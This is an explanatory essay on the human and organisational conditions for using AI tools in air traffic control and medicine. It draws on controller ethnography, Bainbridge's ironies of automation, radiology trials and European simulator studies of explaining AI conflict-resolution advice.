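# What AI needs from people and organisations in air traffic control, aviation and medicine

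## Air traffic control, automation and the meaning of a socio-technical requirement

A socio-technical requirement is a condition for using a technology safely that concerns people, their work and their organisation as well as the technology itself. The idea comes from the study of workplaces. It matters in air traffic control, aviation and medicine because software based on artificial intelligence (AI) now warns and advises people in all three fields, and in a few places chooses actions itself. Mistakes in these fields can kill people. The software's safety depends partly on how well it computes, and partly on who works with it and what else that person has to do at the time.

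### How a flight passes from controller to controller

Air traffic controllers tell pilots when and where to move, to keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing. No single controller follows a flight from start to finish. In *A great relay race in the skies* (2013), NATS, the company that controls traffic over Britain, traced an ordinary flight from London Heathrow to New York and counted about 16 controllers. One in the Heathrow tower approves the departure, a second directs the aircraft along the taxiways, and a third clears it for take-off and watches it up to about 3,000 feet. A controller some 70 miles away, at Swanwick in Hampshire, guides it up to 13,000 feet through the crowded air over London. Another at Swanwick guides it west and up to 26,000 feet. Near the Bristol Channel it enters a block of airspace called Strumble, cruising at around 33,000 feet. An Irish controller takes over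 next, followed by one at Prestwick in Scotland, who handles the flight as far as the mid-Atlantic. On the American side, controllers go through the same sequence in reverse, down to the runway.

Strumble is a sector, a block of airspace for which one controller or a small team is responsible. Sectors have floors and ceilings as well as sides. London Middle, the example sector in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026), extends from flight level 215 to flight level 305, or roughly 21,500 to 30,500 feet (a flight level is a height in hundreds of feet). The sector is above the airspace that serves several of Europe's busiest airports, and most of the aircraft in it are climbing away from London or starting to descend towards airports further north and west.

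Controllers work these sectors in teams, which in Britain are called watches. The members of a watch regularly share the same shifts and look after a group of neighbouring sectors. A watch includes a watch manager, a deputy, several group supervisors, the controllers, trainees learning on live traffic, and around five assistants (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025, *Trustworthy AI*).

Before departure, the airline files a flight plan that gives the route as a string of named points and the requested height for leaving each sector. Neighbouring controllers agree on the terms of each handover before control transfers. The sending controller is supposed to deliver an aircraft that poses no immediate problem. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025), which generates practice traffic for controller training, turns that custom into a rule by requiring each new arrival to stay clear of other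 relevant traffic for at least two minutes after it enters the sector.

### Separation and clearances

A controller's first duty is to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. For the en-route traffic that area controllers handle, NATS (2015) gives this as 1,000 feet vertically or five nautical miles (a little over nine kilometres) horizontally. Either is enough, so one airliner may cross directly above another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart. At 500 knots, which NATS gives as the upper end of normal ground speeds, an aircraft covers five nautical miles in 36 seconds, and two aircraft flying head-on would close that distance in 18 seconds.

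A controller's work consists of looking ahead. Gould and colleagues asked controllers at what point two aircraft begin to matter to each other and found no formal measure, because the answer depends on the sector, the wider situation and the controller's judgement. For their own purposes, they settled on 20 nautical miles, or two to three minutes of flight, for aircraft whose height ranges overlap. iFACTS, a tool at NATS, projects each flight up to 18 minutes ahead.

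Controllers direct aircraft by giving pilots clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as "climb to flight level 310", "turn left ten degrees" or "reduce speed". The pilot reads each clearance back so that the controller can catch a mishearing. Choosing clearances is hard because controllers know only roughly how fast a particular aircraft will climb or descend. Their plans also have to stay safe if the radio fails, so a careful controller will not point two aircraft at each other on the same level, planning to turn one of them later.

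Route design can reduce some of this work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes airspace where satellite-guided routes are seven nautical miles apart. This spacing keeps aircraft on neighbouring routes separate, so controllers need to intervene less.

### Planning traffic hours and days ahead

Controllers can keep aircraft apart minute by minute only if there are not too many of them. Flow management, which different people do on a different timescale, keeps traffic from exceeding what controllers can handle. In Europe, the agency Eurocontrol runs it for more than 40 states. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) sets out three stages of planning. Strategic planning takes place seven days or more before the flights and deals with foreseeable peaks, such as those around sporting events and military exercises. During the last six days, planners compare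 expected traffic with expected capacity and draw up a daily plan. On the day itself, they adjust the plan for bad weather, staff shortages and other unexpected changes.

They first try to make better use of the capacity they have, for instance by splitting a busy sector in two so that each half gets its own controller. They can also send flights through emptier airspace. If neither is enough, they hold demand down by giving aircraft later departure times. SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, an entry in an aviation safety reference work, advises that delay on the ground is preferable to delay in the air.

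Airspace capacity depends more on people than on physical space. Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming*, treat it as a limit on flights per sector that comes mainly from controllers' workload. When two sectors merge in their model, the combined sector can take no more traffic than the one with the higher capacity could take alone, because one team now has to watch the whole area.

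Flow planning leaves much more room for error than a controller's work does. If a flow planner overestimates a sector's capacity for the afternoon, colleagues may notice at midday and reroute some flights. If they don't, the controller on duty is the next safeguard. A controller who misjudges a crossing has only a minute or two to correct the mistake. An AI tool could therefore be acceptable for flow planners but unacceptable for controllers, even with the same error rate.

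### What makes a requirement socio-technical

Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, trace the term "socio-technical" to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in the 1940s and 1950s, where Trist and Bamforth studied how powered machinery changed the way British coal miners organised their work and felt about it. They concluded that a workplace is both a technical and a social system, and that improving either in isolation makes the whole perform worse. The technical system includes tools and processes, while the social system includes skills, roles, goals and the way an organisation makes decisions.

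Many control centres have a short-term conflict alert, software that projects radar tracks forward and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. A technical requirement for it might be that it detects 99 per cent of real conflicts and raises few false alarms. Engineers can test that against recorded radar data without involving a controller.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the alert sounds 45 seconds before separation is lost. The controller is speaking to another pilot and needs 10 seconds to finish. Understanding the conflict and choosing a way out takes 15 seconds, giving the instruction and hearing it read back takes 10, and the aircraft needs another 20 to move far enough. Together these steps take 55 seconds, so the alert is correct but comes too late to prevent the loss of separation. It fails a socio-technical requirement that a controller who is handling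 as much traffic as the sector allows must have time to understand the warning and issue an instruction that the pilot can carry out before separation is lost.

SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, puts the warning time at up to two minutes and expects controllers to assess each alert immediately. The definition in SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL STCA Specification and Guidance Material* (2022) requires the alert to come "in a timely manner", but what counts as timely depends on the controller who has to respond. An engineer could make the software predict further ahead, but this would cause more false alarms because predictions of an aircraft's position become less accurate further into the future, and people who hear many false alarms respond less readily to the next one. A manager could instead reduce the number of aircraft in the sector or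 assign a second controller to it. Any of these changes might meet the requirement, but only the first involves the software, and a test on recorded data would not show whether any of them had worked.

### Four functions that a machine can take over

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation as a machine independently performing a function that a person used to carry out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Each can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so it makes little sense to ask how automated a system is without specifying the function.

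The conflict alert can serve as the air traffic example and the sepsis alert as the medical one. A sepsis alert is software that searches hospital records for signs that a patient is developing sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection.

| Function | Short-term conflict alert | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic: radar supplies positions and heights | Partly automatic: the software reads the record, but staff take many of the measurements and order the blood tests |
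| Analysing it | Automatic: projects tracks and flags a conflict | Automatic: calculates a risk and flags the patient |
| Deciding | Controller chooses a clearance | Clinician decides whether it is sepsis and what to give |
| Acting | Controller speaks, pilot flies | Nurses and doctors treat the patient |

On this scheme, both tools are decision support tools, which warn, predict or advise while a person decides. They differ in the first row because radar keeps turning however busy the controller is, whereas a sepsis alert can fall behind the patient's condition if a nurse has had no time to record a temperature. An agent is software that chooses actions itself, such as clearances, for a person to approve or supervise, so it performs the third function and perhaps the fourth. Europe's draft rules for AI in aviation mark a similar progression with their own levels.

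Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automating some of a person's work changes the work that remains.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the best-known account of how that happens. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

It begins with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and want to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be specified in advance. The tasks the designer could not work out how to automate go to the operator, often with little thought about support. These tasks are to check that the automatic system is working and to step in when it is not.

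Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long period of watching a machine do the job, the experienced operator may perform more like a novice. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people readily recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would have no chance to acquire those skills.

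Someone in continuous control knows what is going on and what is likely to happen next. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has not had that time. And because control mostly passes to a person when something has gone wrong, that operator faces an unusual situation that needs more skill than normal work does.

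Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Even with an alarm, someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper difficulty is that if the organisation installed the computer because it makes decisions better and faster than people, a person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

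Automation removes the easy and frequent parts of a job, which were also practice for the hard and rare parts. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest spending on human training. She suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she recommends that the computer use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if a faster method exists.

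Automation can still be worthwhile despite these problems. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. The problems are also more serious with some tools than with others. Controllers who use a conflict alert still separate aircraft all day and so stay in practice, whereas an agent that issued the routine clearances would take that practice away. When something goes wrong, air traffic can't be shut down as a factory process sometimes can, because aircraft in the air have to keep flying while somebody works out the problem.

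Three terms for the human side of these problems recur in research on AI at work:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The safeguard is knowing where a tool is dependable and where it is less so, boundaries that Procter and Rouncefield call trust contours.
- Loss of awareness when out of the loop is what happens to a person who supervises a process without taking part in it: they no longer have an up-to-date understanding of its state, and need time to recover one before they can act well.
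- Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken over part of it, which researchers have tried to measure among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies.

### Medicine beside aviation

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review from the German Aerospace Center, lists aviation and medicine among the fields where designers most need to consider what human operators require. The comparison is fair because in both fields trained professionals are responsible for other people's lives, often under time pressure, and hand aircraft or patients over to colleagues at the end of a shift or the edge of a sector.

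Controllers and doctors differ in how long they have to decide, though. A controller has minutes and sometimes seconds. A radiologist can usually put a difficult image aside and ask a colleague, while an emergency team often cannot. A controller's decision can also put more people at risk, since one bad clearance can endanger two full airliners, while a doctor's decision normally concerns one patient. Software narrows that gap, because a badly chosen alert threshold affects every patient in the hospital, one after another.

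Controllers' licences are narrow. According to NATS, learning to work a sector without supervision can take up to a year, and most controllers are qualified on just two sectors. A medical licence is much broader and is supplemented by specialist certificates and each hospital's own permissions, so two doctors who use the same tool may have had very different preparation for it.

Aviation also detects its errors more readily than medicine does. Radar records show when two aircraft came too close, and British and European law requires controllers and pilots to report such events. Hospitals have reporting systems too, but the duty to report varies from place to place. Harm is also harder to recognise in someone who was already ill, because the effects of a missed warning may look like the ordinary course of the disease.

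## How British controllers decide when to rely on their tools

British controllers have worked for decades with software that is sometimes wrong. Rob Procter of the University of Warwick and Mark Rouncefield of the University of Siegen have been studying how controllers cope with it. Their research is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute that is developing AI agents for air traffic control. *Trustworthy AI* reported the first findings in 2025, and *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) added to them.

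The two researchers used ethnography, which means watching people in their normal surroundings and asking them about what they do. They observed work in two British operations rooms and sat in on trainees' simulator sessions. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. This method is good for learning about working habits, which people often leave out of a questionnaire because they take them for granted, but it is poor for measuring how common a habit is. The researchers do not report how many of the 12 controllers held each view, and they did not compare what controllers told them about a tool with a log of its warnings.

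None of the controllers observed in the ethnography worked with an AI agent, because no agents were in use. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), today's tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do about them. Any conclusion about agents drawn from the ethnography is therefore an extrapolation from how controllers use these tools.

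### Learning where a tool goes wrong

In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), Procter quotes a controller who remembered that colleagues were nervous when the short-term conflict alert arrived, because they did not know how it would behave. They soon gained confidence in it. The controller roughly estimated that its predictions were correct "98% of the time, or whatever they are", and said that controllers learned the few situations in which they were wrong.

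Much of what controllers learn about their tools comes from colleagues. One controller described watching which flight levels and shortcuts other people use, asking them why, and adjusting technique to match. Over time each watch develops its own ways of using the equipment and the airspace, though another controller stressed that all the watches have the same goal. Colleagues can warn each other about weaknesses they have never met themselves, but because this sharing is informal, a controller on a different watch may hear about them much later.

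In the most detailed example in *Trustworthy AI*, a controller wants an aircraft to climb, and the tool shows many potential conflicts with other traffic. The controller estimated that at least half of them "were never conflicts". The display could be overwhelming, and the skill lay in telling real conflicts from false warnings.

Procter and Rouncefield do not name the tool or explain why its warnings were wrong, but an invented case can show what weeding out such warnings might involve. An aircraft is climbing through flight level 220 and the pilot wants to continue to 300. The tool marks four of the 20 other aircraft in the area. Two of the four will cross the climbing aircraft's path a long way ahead and would come close to it only if it climbed unusually slowly. The software allows for a slow climb because it has no data on the aircraft's weight. The controller has seen hundreds of the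 same type leave London on short flights with little fuel, and can see on the radar that this one is climbing briskly, so those two warnings can wait. The other two aircraft are real conflicts. One is cruising at flight level 260 a few miles ahead, and the other is approaching from the opposite direction at 290. The controller clears the climb only to 250, which is 1,000 feet below the lower of the two, and then to 300 once both have passed.

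A controller who believed all four warnings would have kept the aircraft low for longer. That is safe, but it burns fuel and probably takes more radio calls, and once controllers are sure of safety, they also try to give few instructions and keep traffic moving. Dismissing a real conflict would be much worse, so a controller in doubt has good reason to treat a warning as real, and some do lean towards caution. One said that about 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on", but that they had been caught out in certain situations and now watched those more closely.

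A tool can be right 90 per cent of the time even when half of its warnings are false. In the invented case, it marked two real conflicts and left 16 harmless aircraft unmarked, so it was right about 18 of the 20 aircraft, but two of its four warnings were false. A single figure for reliability is not much use to a controller, who needs to know separately how far to believe the tool when it shows a warning and when it shows none.

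These controllers have learned how far they can trust their tools in different situations. Procter and Rouncefield compare these differences in trust to the contours of a landscape, and argue that controllers keep revising their map of it as they gain experience. From this they draw their main claim, that an AI tool does not have to be perfect to be useful in air traffic control. Controllers do have to recognise when they can't rely on it, and know what to do in those situations.

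### Cross-checking and the trust architecture

Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers use their understanding of how a tool works as well as what they remember of its weak spots, and that they check anything doubtful against their other tools. Controllers are trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

Conflict detection for upper airspace bases its predictions on the clearances that controllers have issued. If a pilot mishears a clearance and nobody catches the mistake in the readback, the prediction will be wrong, but the radar will show the aircraft climbing through the level where it should have stopped. Comparing the prediction with the radar helps because the two can fail separately. If both displays took their heights from the same faulty instrument, they would show the same wrong height.

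Controllers judge colleagues in a similar way. When they work next to an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more agreements unspoken and use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster and on less fuel. With someone unfamiliar or newly qualified, they work more formally and state their intentions explicitly. They also keep track of how busy their neighbours are, so they can pick a good moment to ask for something. They trust even a stranger to some extent, because they trust the training and examinations that the stranger must have passed.

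The 2026 paper calls these interpersonal, institutional and technological trust, and together a trust architecture. The parts depend on each other. For example, a tip about false warnings is only as reliable as the colleague who passes it on, and both people learned in training to check. The idea describes how the work is done, but nobody has tested it by weakening one part to see whether safety suffers. It does suggest practical questions for a manager about to introduce a new tool, such as whether people on a watch will still be able to see what their neighbours are doing.

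### Flight strips and the checking they prompted

Sociologists had already found in the early 1990s that safety in British control rooms depended on people checking things. Dave Randall and Richard Harper did the fieldwork for a Lancaster University team of sociologists and computer scientists led by John Hughes and Ian Sommerville, according to the University of St Andrews' *Control Rooms*. The control room they studied had 16 suites, or groups of desks. At each suite, two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief could see and overhear one another while they reconciled the radar with rows of paper flight strips, according to the University of St Andrews' *Multiple Representations of Information*.

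A flight strip is a slip of paper with the details of one flight. The 1992 newsletter in *Faltering from ethnography to design by Bentley, Hughes, et al* (2020) describes how controllers used these strips. They could work without radar if they had to, but not without the strips. A controller who told a pilot to climb to flight level 220 drew an upward arrow and wrote 220 on the strip. When the pilot acknowledged the instruction, the controller crossed out the old level. When the aircraft reached the new level, the controller ticked it. Anyone at the suite could then read what a colleague had done with that aircraft.

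The team wanted to help engineers design an electronic replacement for the strips. Their fieldwork suggested that having the computer sort the strips would be a mistake, even though controllers usually put them in order of arrival time, which a computer can do instantly. To put a strip in its place by hand, a controller had to read it and look at the strips around it, and this was often when they noticed a future conflict. If the computer did the sorting, controllers might not look at a strip until the aircraft needed attention. The Lancaster researchers also thought that controllers had rejected earlier attempts at automation because the designers had not understood how controllers divided the work among themselves.

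Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992), in *From ethnographic record to system design*, warned more generally that engineers risked overlooking features of cooperative work. Mackay reached a similar view in *Is Paper Safer?* after spending four months with a team of Paris controllers and comparing eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. She concluded that too little was known to simply get rid of the paper. Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020), in *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, report that electronic strips have since replaced paper in Europe's control centres for lower airspace. Paper was therefore not indispensable, but the argument about sorting still stands because it concerns the moment of attention, which a designer can keep or remove on a screen as well as on a desk.

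These studies discussed trust between colleagues at length but said little about trust in software. So did *Dead Reckoning* (2021), based on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's research on American air traffic control between 1998 and 2003. Vaughan found that watches have distinctive cultures and use their tools differently, and the British interviews support this. *Trustworthy AI* suggests that trust in technology was not an important problem in the older research because of the equipment of the time. A paper strip makes no predictions, so a controller using one does not have to learn when predictions are wrong. Harper and Hughes did write about getting technology to work in air traffic control, in *What a f-ing system* (1992). Procter and Rouncefield cite that chapter for its observation that controllers regard their work as a craft.

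### Radiologists and a tool that gave no reasons

Before they studied air traffic control, Procter and Rouncefield had studied the same habit of learning a tool's weaknesses in hospitals, where they thought much less of it. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) brings together three of their earlier field studies of breast cancer care.

In the first study, two radiologists in the British screening programme read each set of mammograms (breast X-rays). The first reader recommended whether to call the woman back and added a short comment for the second reader, who knew what a colleague would mean by it and could disagree. The second study followed the meetings at which surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and nurses agree on treatment. Each specialist presents findings in turn, and the others can ask what they are based on. In both settings, people trusted a judgement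 partly because the person who made it had to be able to defend it.

The third study was a trial of prototype software that engineers had designed to replace the first reader. It marked suspicious areas on the mammogram without giving reasons, so radiologists had to supply their own, especially when they disagreed with a mark. One decided that a row of marks were all on "innocent things". Another attributed a mark to an artefact, a flaw in the image, and said that the software often produced such marks along the edge of the film.

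That second remark describes a trust contour without using the term. The hospital paper calls this kind of knowledge a biography of the system and describes it as likely to be "partial and inaccurate". The radiologists had pieced it together from marks they happened to remember, without knowing how the software worked. The software also produced a great many false marks. It never showed an improvement in real use, and the screening programme never adopted it.

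The same researchers treat knowledge from experience as a weak substitute for an explanation in medicine but as a foundation of safety in air traffic control. The difference may be justified. Controllers receive training on their tools, have some idea of how they work and can check them against radar. A controller who sets a warning aside also sees within minutes whether the aircraft pass safely. A radiologist who dismisses a tool's mark on a tumour may not find out for a year or more, or ever if the patient goes to another hospital. The claim that knowing a tool's limits is enough is therefore more convincing where people learn those limits by seeing outcomes soon and often.

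### Failures nobody has met and software that changes

Even controllers learn about some weaknesses in their tools only after the tools fail. The controller who had been "caught out" knew about that weakness because the tool had already failed there at least once. Controllers learn a lot from experience about false warnings, which happen every day and do little harm, but much less about rare failures.

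Suppose a controller sees roughly 20 warnings a shift over 150 shifts a year, or 3,000 warnings, and none reveals a particular fault. If every warning has the same independent chance *p* of revealing it, the chance of seeing no sign of it in *n* warnings is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a year with no sign of the fault, the controller can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that it appears less than once in 1,000 warnings. A watch has about 15 controllers, according to Stuff. If they all shared everything they saw, they would have 45,000 warnings to go on and could lower the limit to one in 15,000. A fault at that rate would still appear about three times a year on that watch alone.

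The true position is probably worse, because faults are not spread evenly. A tool may work well in ordinary traffic but fail on the day a storm closes half the usual routes, and controllers could not learn this from thousands of warnings on ordinary days. They also lose some of the evidence by acting on warnings, because once a controller turns an aircraft away, nobody learns whether the conflict would have happened. If the tool misses a conflict, the controller finds out only if someone notices it by other means.

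Updates can also make knowledge that was once correct dangerous. If the supplier of the climb tool improves its predictions so that warnings that used to be false are now mostly right, a controller with ten years' practice in dismissing them may go on doing so. For the parts of the software that have changed, the count of clean warnings has to restart from zero. Engineers who change a written rule can usually tell controllers which situations the change affects. That is harder with a model that learns from data, because retraining can change its output in situations that nobody meant to affect.

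Procter and colleagues point out that performance can also drift without any update, when the cases the software receives begin to differ from those it learned from. They note that British screening radiologists already undergo regular audits for a similar reason, and they propose keeping a shared record of every conclusion the software reaches and what turned out to be true. Users could search it for cases like the one in front of them, and would have grounds for caution if they found none. An air traffic version could pair each warning with the radar tracks of what happened next. This would replace impressions such as "at least half" with counts, and show within weeks whether an update had moved the contours. A controller with two minutes to act could not search the record, so someone else would have to study it and pass on the results through training.

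The claim that a tool need not be perfect therefore holds for faults that are common enough for controllers to learn and stable enough for that knowledge to stay correct. For rarer or changing faults, safety depends on controllers having their own view of the traffic, so that they would notice something was wrong even without knowing why. They currently have that view because they still direct the traffic themselves.

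### Supervising an agent or taking its advice

An agent might change that. Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways a controller and an agent could work as a team. In one, the agent controls the sector while the controller supervises and intervenes if an action it proposes is inappropriate. In the other, the controller controls the sector and can accept or reject actions the agent recommends. Awad and Procter discuss both more fully in *Automation and the Ecology of Expertise in Air Traffic Control*, which they submitted to the same 2026 symposium.

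Either way, the controller has to judge a clearance, which is harder than judging a warning. A warning concerns two aircraft, and the controller may be able to check it with a glance at the radar. A clearance affects every aircraft nearby, and there are often several acceptable alternatives, so a mediocre one is hard to notice. Its drawbacks may appear only ten minutes later, in the next sector. Controllers would get slower and vaguer feedback than from a conflict warning, which would put them closer to the radiologists' position.

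The controllers Procter interviewed seem to have recognised this difficulty. They were cautiously optimistic, and one pointed out that an agent could consider a flight's entire path, whereas a controller sees one sector. They also worried about "black boxes", and one was interested in an agent's suggestions only "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Procter proposes in Stuff that an agent should always show which aircraft it is taking into account and why. A controller could then see at once if it had left out an aircraft that mattered. We would need experiments, rather than interviews, to find out whether such displays help people catch bad advice.

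Supervising an agent could also erode controllers' skills. Procter and Rouncefield point to a British rule under which controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their validation, the permission to work a particular sector. If hours spent supervising an agent counted towards the 14, controllers could stay valid while their skills faded. If those hours didn't count, managers would have to schedule time for each controller to handle traffic without the agent. Some of that time would have to be busy, since quiet hours are poor preparation for taking over a crowded sector. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating people between roles, keeping up hands-on controlling and teaching controllers about the agent's methods and limits, but they have not tested any of these measures.

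The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations takes a stricter position. IFATCA (2025) argues that much of what controllers know is tacit, meaning they learn it through practice and can't easily put it into words or pass it on. Its provisional policy opposes any licence that would authorise a controller to provide a service based solely on the automation. Someone with such a licence could supervise an agent for as long as it worked, but would have no experience of separating the same traffic by hand.

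## Experiments on explaining AI advice to controllers

Researchers use "transparency" to mean a display of what the software takes into account, what it proposes and why. The controller who wanted an agent to show why its suggestion was a good idea was asking for this. In the early 2020s, three SESAR-funded European projects (MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS) built such displays and tried them on controllers in simulators. In each project, software proposed ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft, a decision that today's tools leave to the controller.

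A display like this might lead controllers to accept more advice, to like the tool more, or to catch more of its mistakes. These outcomes are easy to confuse. In an invented example, software gives 100 pieces of advice, five of which are wrong. With one display, controllers accept 93 of the 95 good pieces and four of the five bad ones. With another, they accept 85 good pieces and one bad one. Controllers accept 97 per cent of the advice with the first display and 86 per cent with the second, but they also accept four times as many errors with the first.

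### MAHALO and advice in the controller's own style

The MAHALO researchers varied the conformance and transparency of the advice. Conformance is how closely the advice matches the controller's own way of solving a conflict. Transparency, in their experiment, was how much of the reasoning behind the advice appeared on the screen.

One conflict can show how the two interact. Two airliners are 45 nautical miles apart at the same level, both flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at 68 degrees. (MAHALO used that angle in one of its scenarios, and the other figures are invented.) If neither turns, they will meet in five minutes. If the controller turns one by an angle *θ* to pass behind the other, they will be 45 × sin(*θ*/2) nautical miles apart at their closest point. A 15-degree turn gives 5.9 miles and a 20-degree turn gives 7.8, so both meet the five-mile minimum.

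A controller who likes a margin of about eight miles would choose a 20-degree turn. Advice to turn 20 degrees therefore conforms to this controller's style, while advice to turn 15 degrees does not, although it is safe and keeps the aircraft closer to its route. At MAHALO's lowest level of transparency, the screen showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram that marked in red the headings that would cause a conflict. The highest level also had a written explanation, which included the software's target separation. This controller might accept the 15-degree turn after seeing only the line, but after reading that the target is 5.9 miles, might understand the advice better and therefore add five degrees.

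*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an account of the project's first results, gives the four combinations nicknames. Strange advice is "Stupid AI" without an explanation and "Peculiar AI" with one. Conforming advice is "Confusing AI" without an explanation and "Perfect AI" with one. The paper describes conforming advice as "the right thing", which assumes that the controller's own solution is right, although software that copied a controller's bad habit would also conform.

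Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them: 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of about 17. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The researchers used these solutions to derive personal advice for each controller and group advice that reflected the controllers' shared preferences. A third kind, which they called optimal, was meant to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible, regardless of controllers' preferences.

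Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn when it found a conflict. They faced each of two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advice and transparency. They could accept the turn, alter it slightly, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's height instead. Only the Swedish group could reject the advice and direct the other aircraft instead. After each response, the controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood it.

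Greater transparency had no significant overall effect on any of these measures. In one Italian scenario, agreement with group advice rose as the screen showed more, but agreement with personal and optimal advice fell. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail helped controllers notice when the software's target separation differed from the one they preferred. A further comparison in the same scenario, with the full explanation on screen, supports this. Controllers whose usual margin was close to that of the optimal advice typically left the advised separation unchanged, while those whose usual margin was further away typically changed it by 2.6 nautical miles.

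The results for conformance were stronger but contradictory. In one Swedish scenario, controllers averaged 0.7 miles from the separation that the personal advice aimed for, and 2.0 miles from the optimal advice's target. In an Italian scenario with the same geometry, the distances were 1.6 miles for personal advice and 0.5 miles for optimal advice.

Part of the trouble was that the personal advice did not closely match how each controller solved conflicts. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the advice on patterns in six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions to the same conflict. In that Italian scenario, when the screen showed only the line, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimal advice. "Optimal" also meant a separation of about seven miles in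 Italy but more than ten in Sweden. The paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable therefore depends heavily on the 14 Swedish controllers.

An earlier project, MUFASA, tested conformance more directly by replaying 16 controllers' own past solutions to them in disguise. Westin and colleagues report that the controllers accepted these solutions more often than other advice and responded to them faster. The controllers still rejected some of their own solutions when they believed a machine had produced them, so their response to advice can evidently depend on its apparent source as well as its content. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* describes further simulations with 14 controllers, which Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran to find out why controllers had rejected their own solutions.

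### ARTIMATION and the popular black box

ARTIMATION compared three ways of presenting the same kind of solution. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested them on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students at the end of their training in Toulouse. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use.

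The "black box" display showed the proposed paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would come into conflict. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last point at which the controller could act.

All 11 experts and six of the 10 students preferred the black box. Three students preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. On a scale from one to five, experts rated their understanding of how the solution came about at 4.0 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. These differences were not statistically significant. Experts and students together understood the black box significantly better than the storyboard, but their trust in the tool did not differ significantly between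 the displays.

Experts said the black box was easy to follow and let them decide sooner. Participants worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar, and that someone absorbed in the storyboard could lose track of other traffic. Familiarity may also have helped the black box, since it resembled tools the experts already used and they had little training on the others.

Despite its name, the black box showed exactly what would happen if the controller followed the algorithm's solution, though it hid how the algorithm had searched for it. An expert could see the paths and the predicted distance and judge whether they were acceptable. The experts' preference is therefore evidence that they wanted to see the consequences of advice more than the search that produced it, not that they would follow advice blindly.

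Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, studied the same 21 participants but compared only the black box and the heat map. They measured mental workload with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their workload index divides the strength of one rhythm at the front of the head by that of another further back, and it rises with effort. The index was significantly lower with the heat map for both experts and students. Lower workload would be good if it meant that people understood the advice more quickly, but it could also mean that they checked it less.

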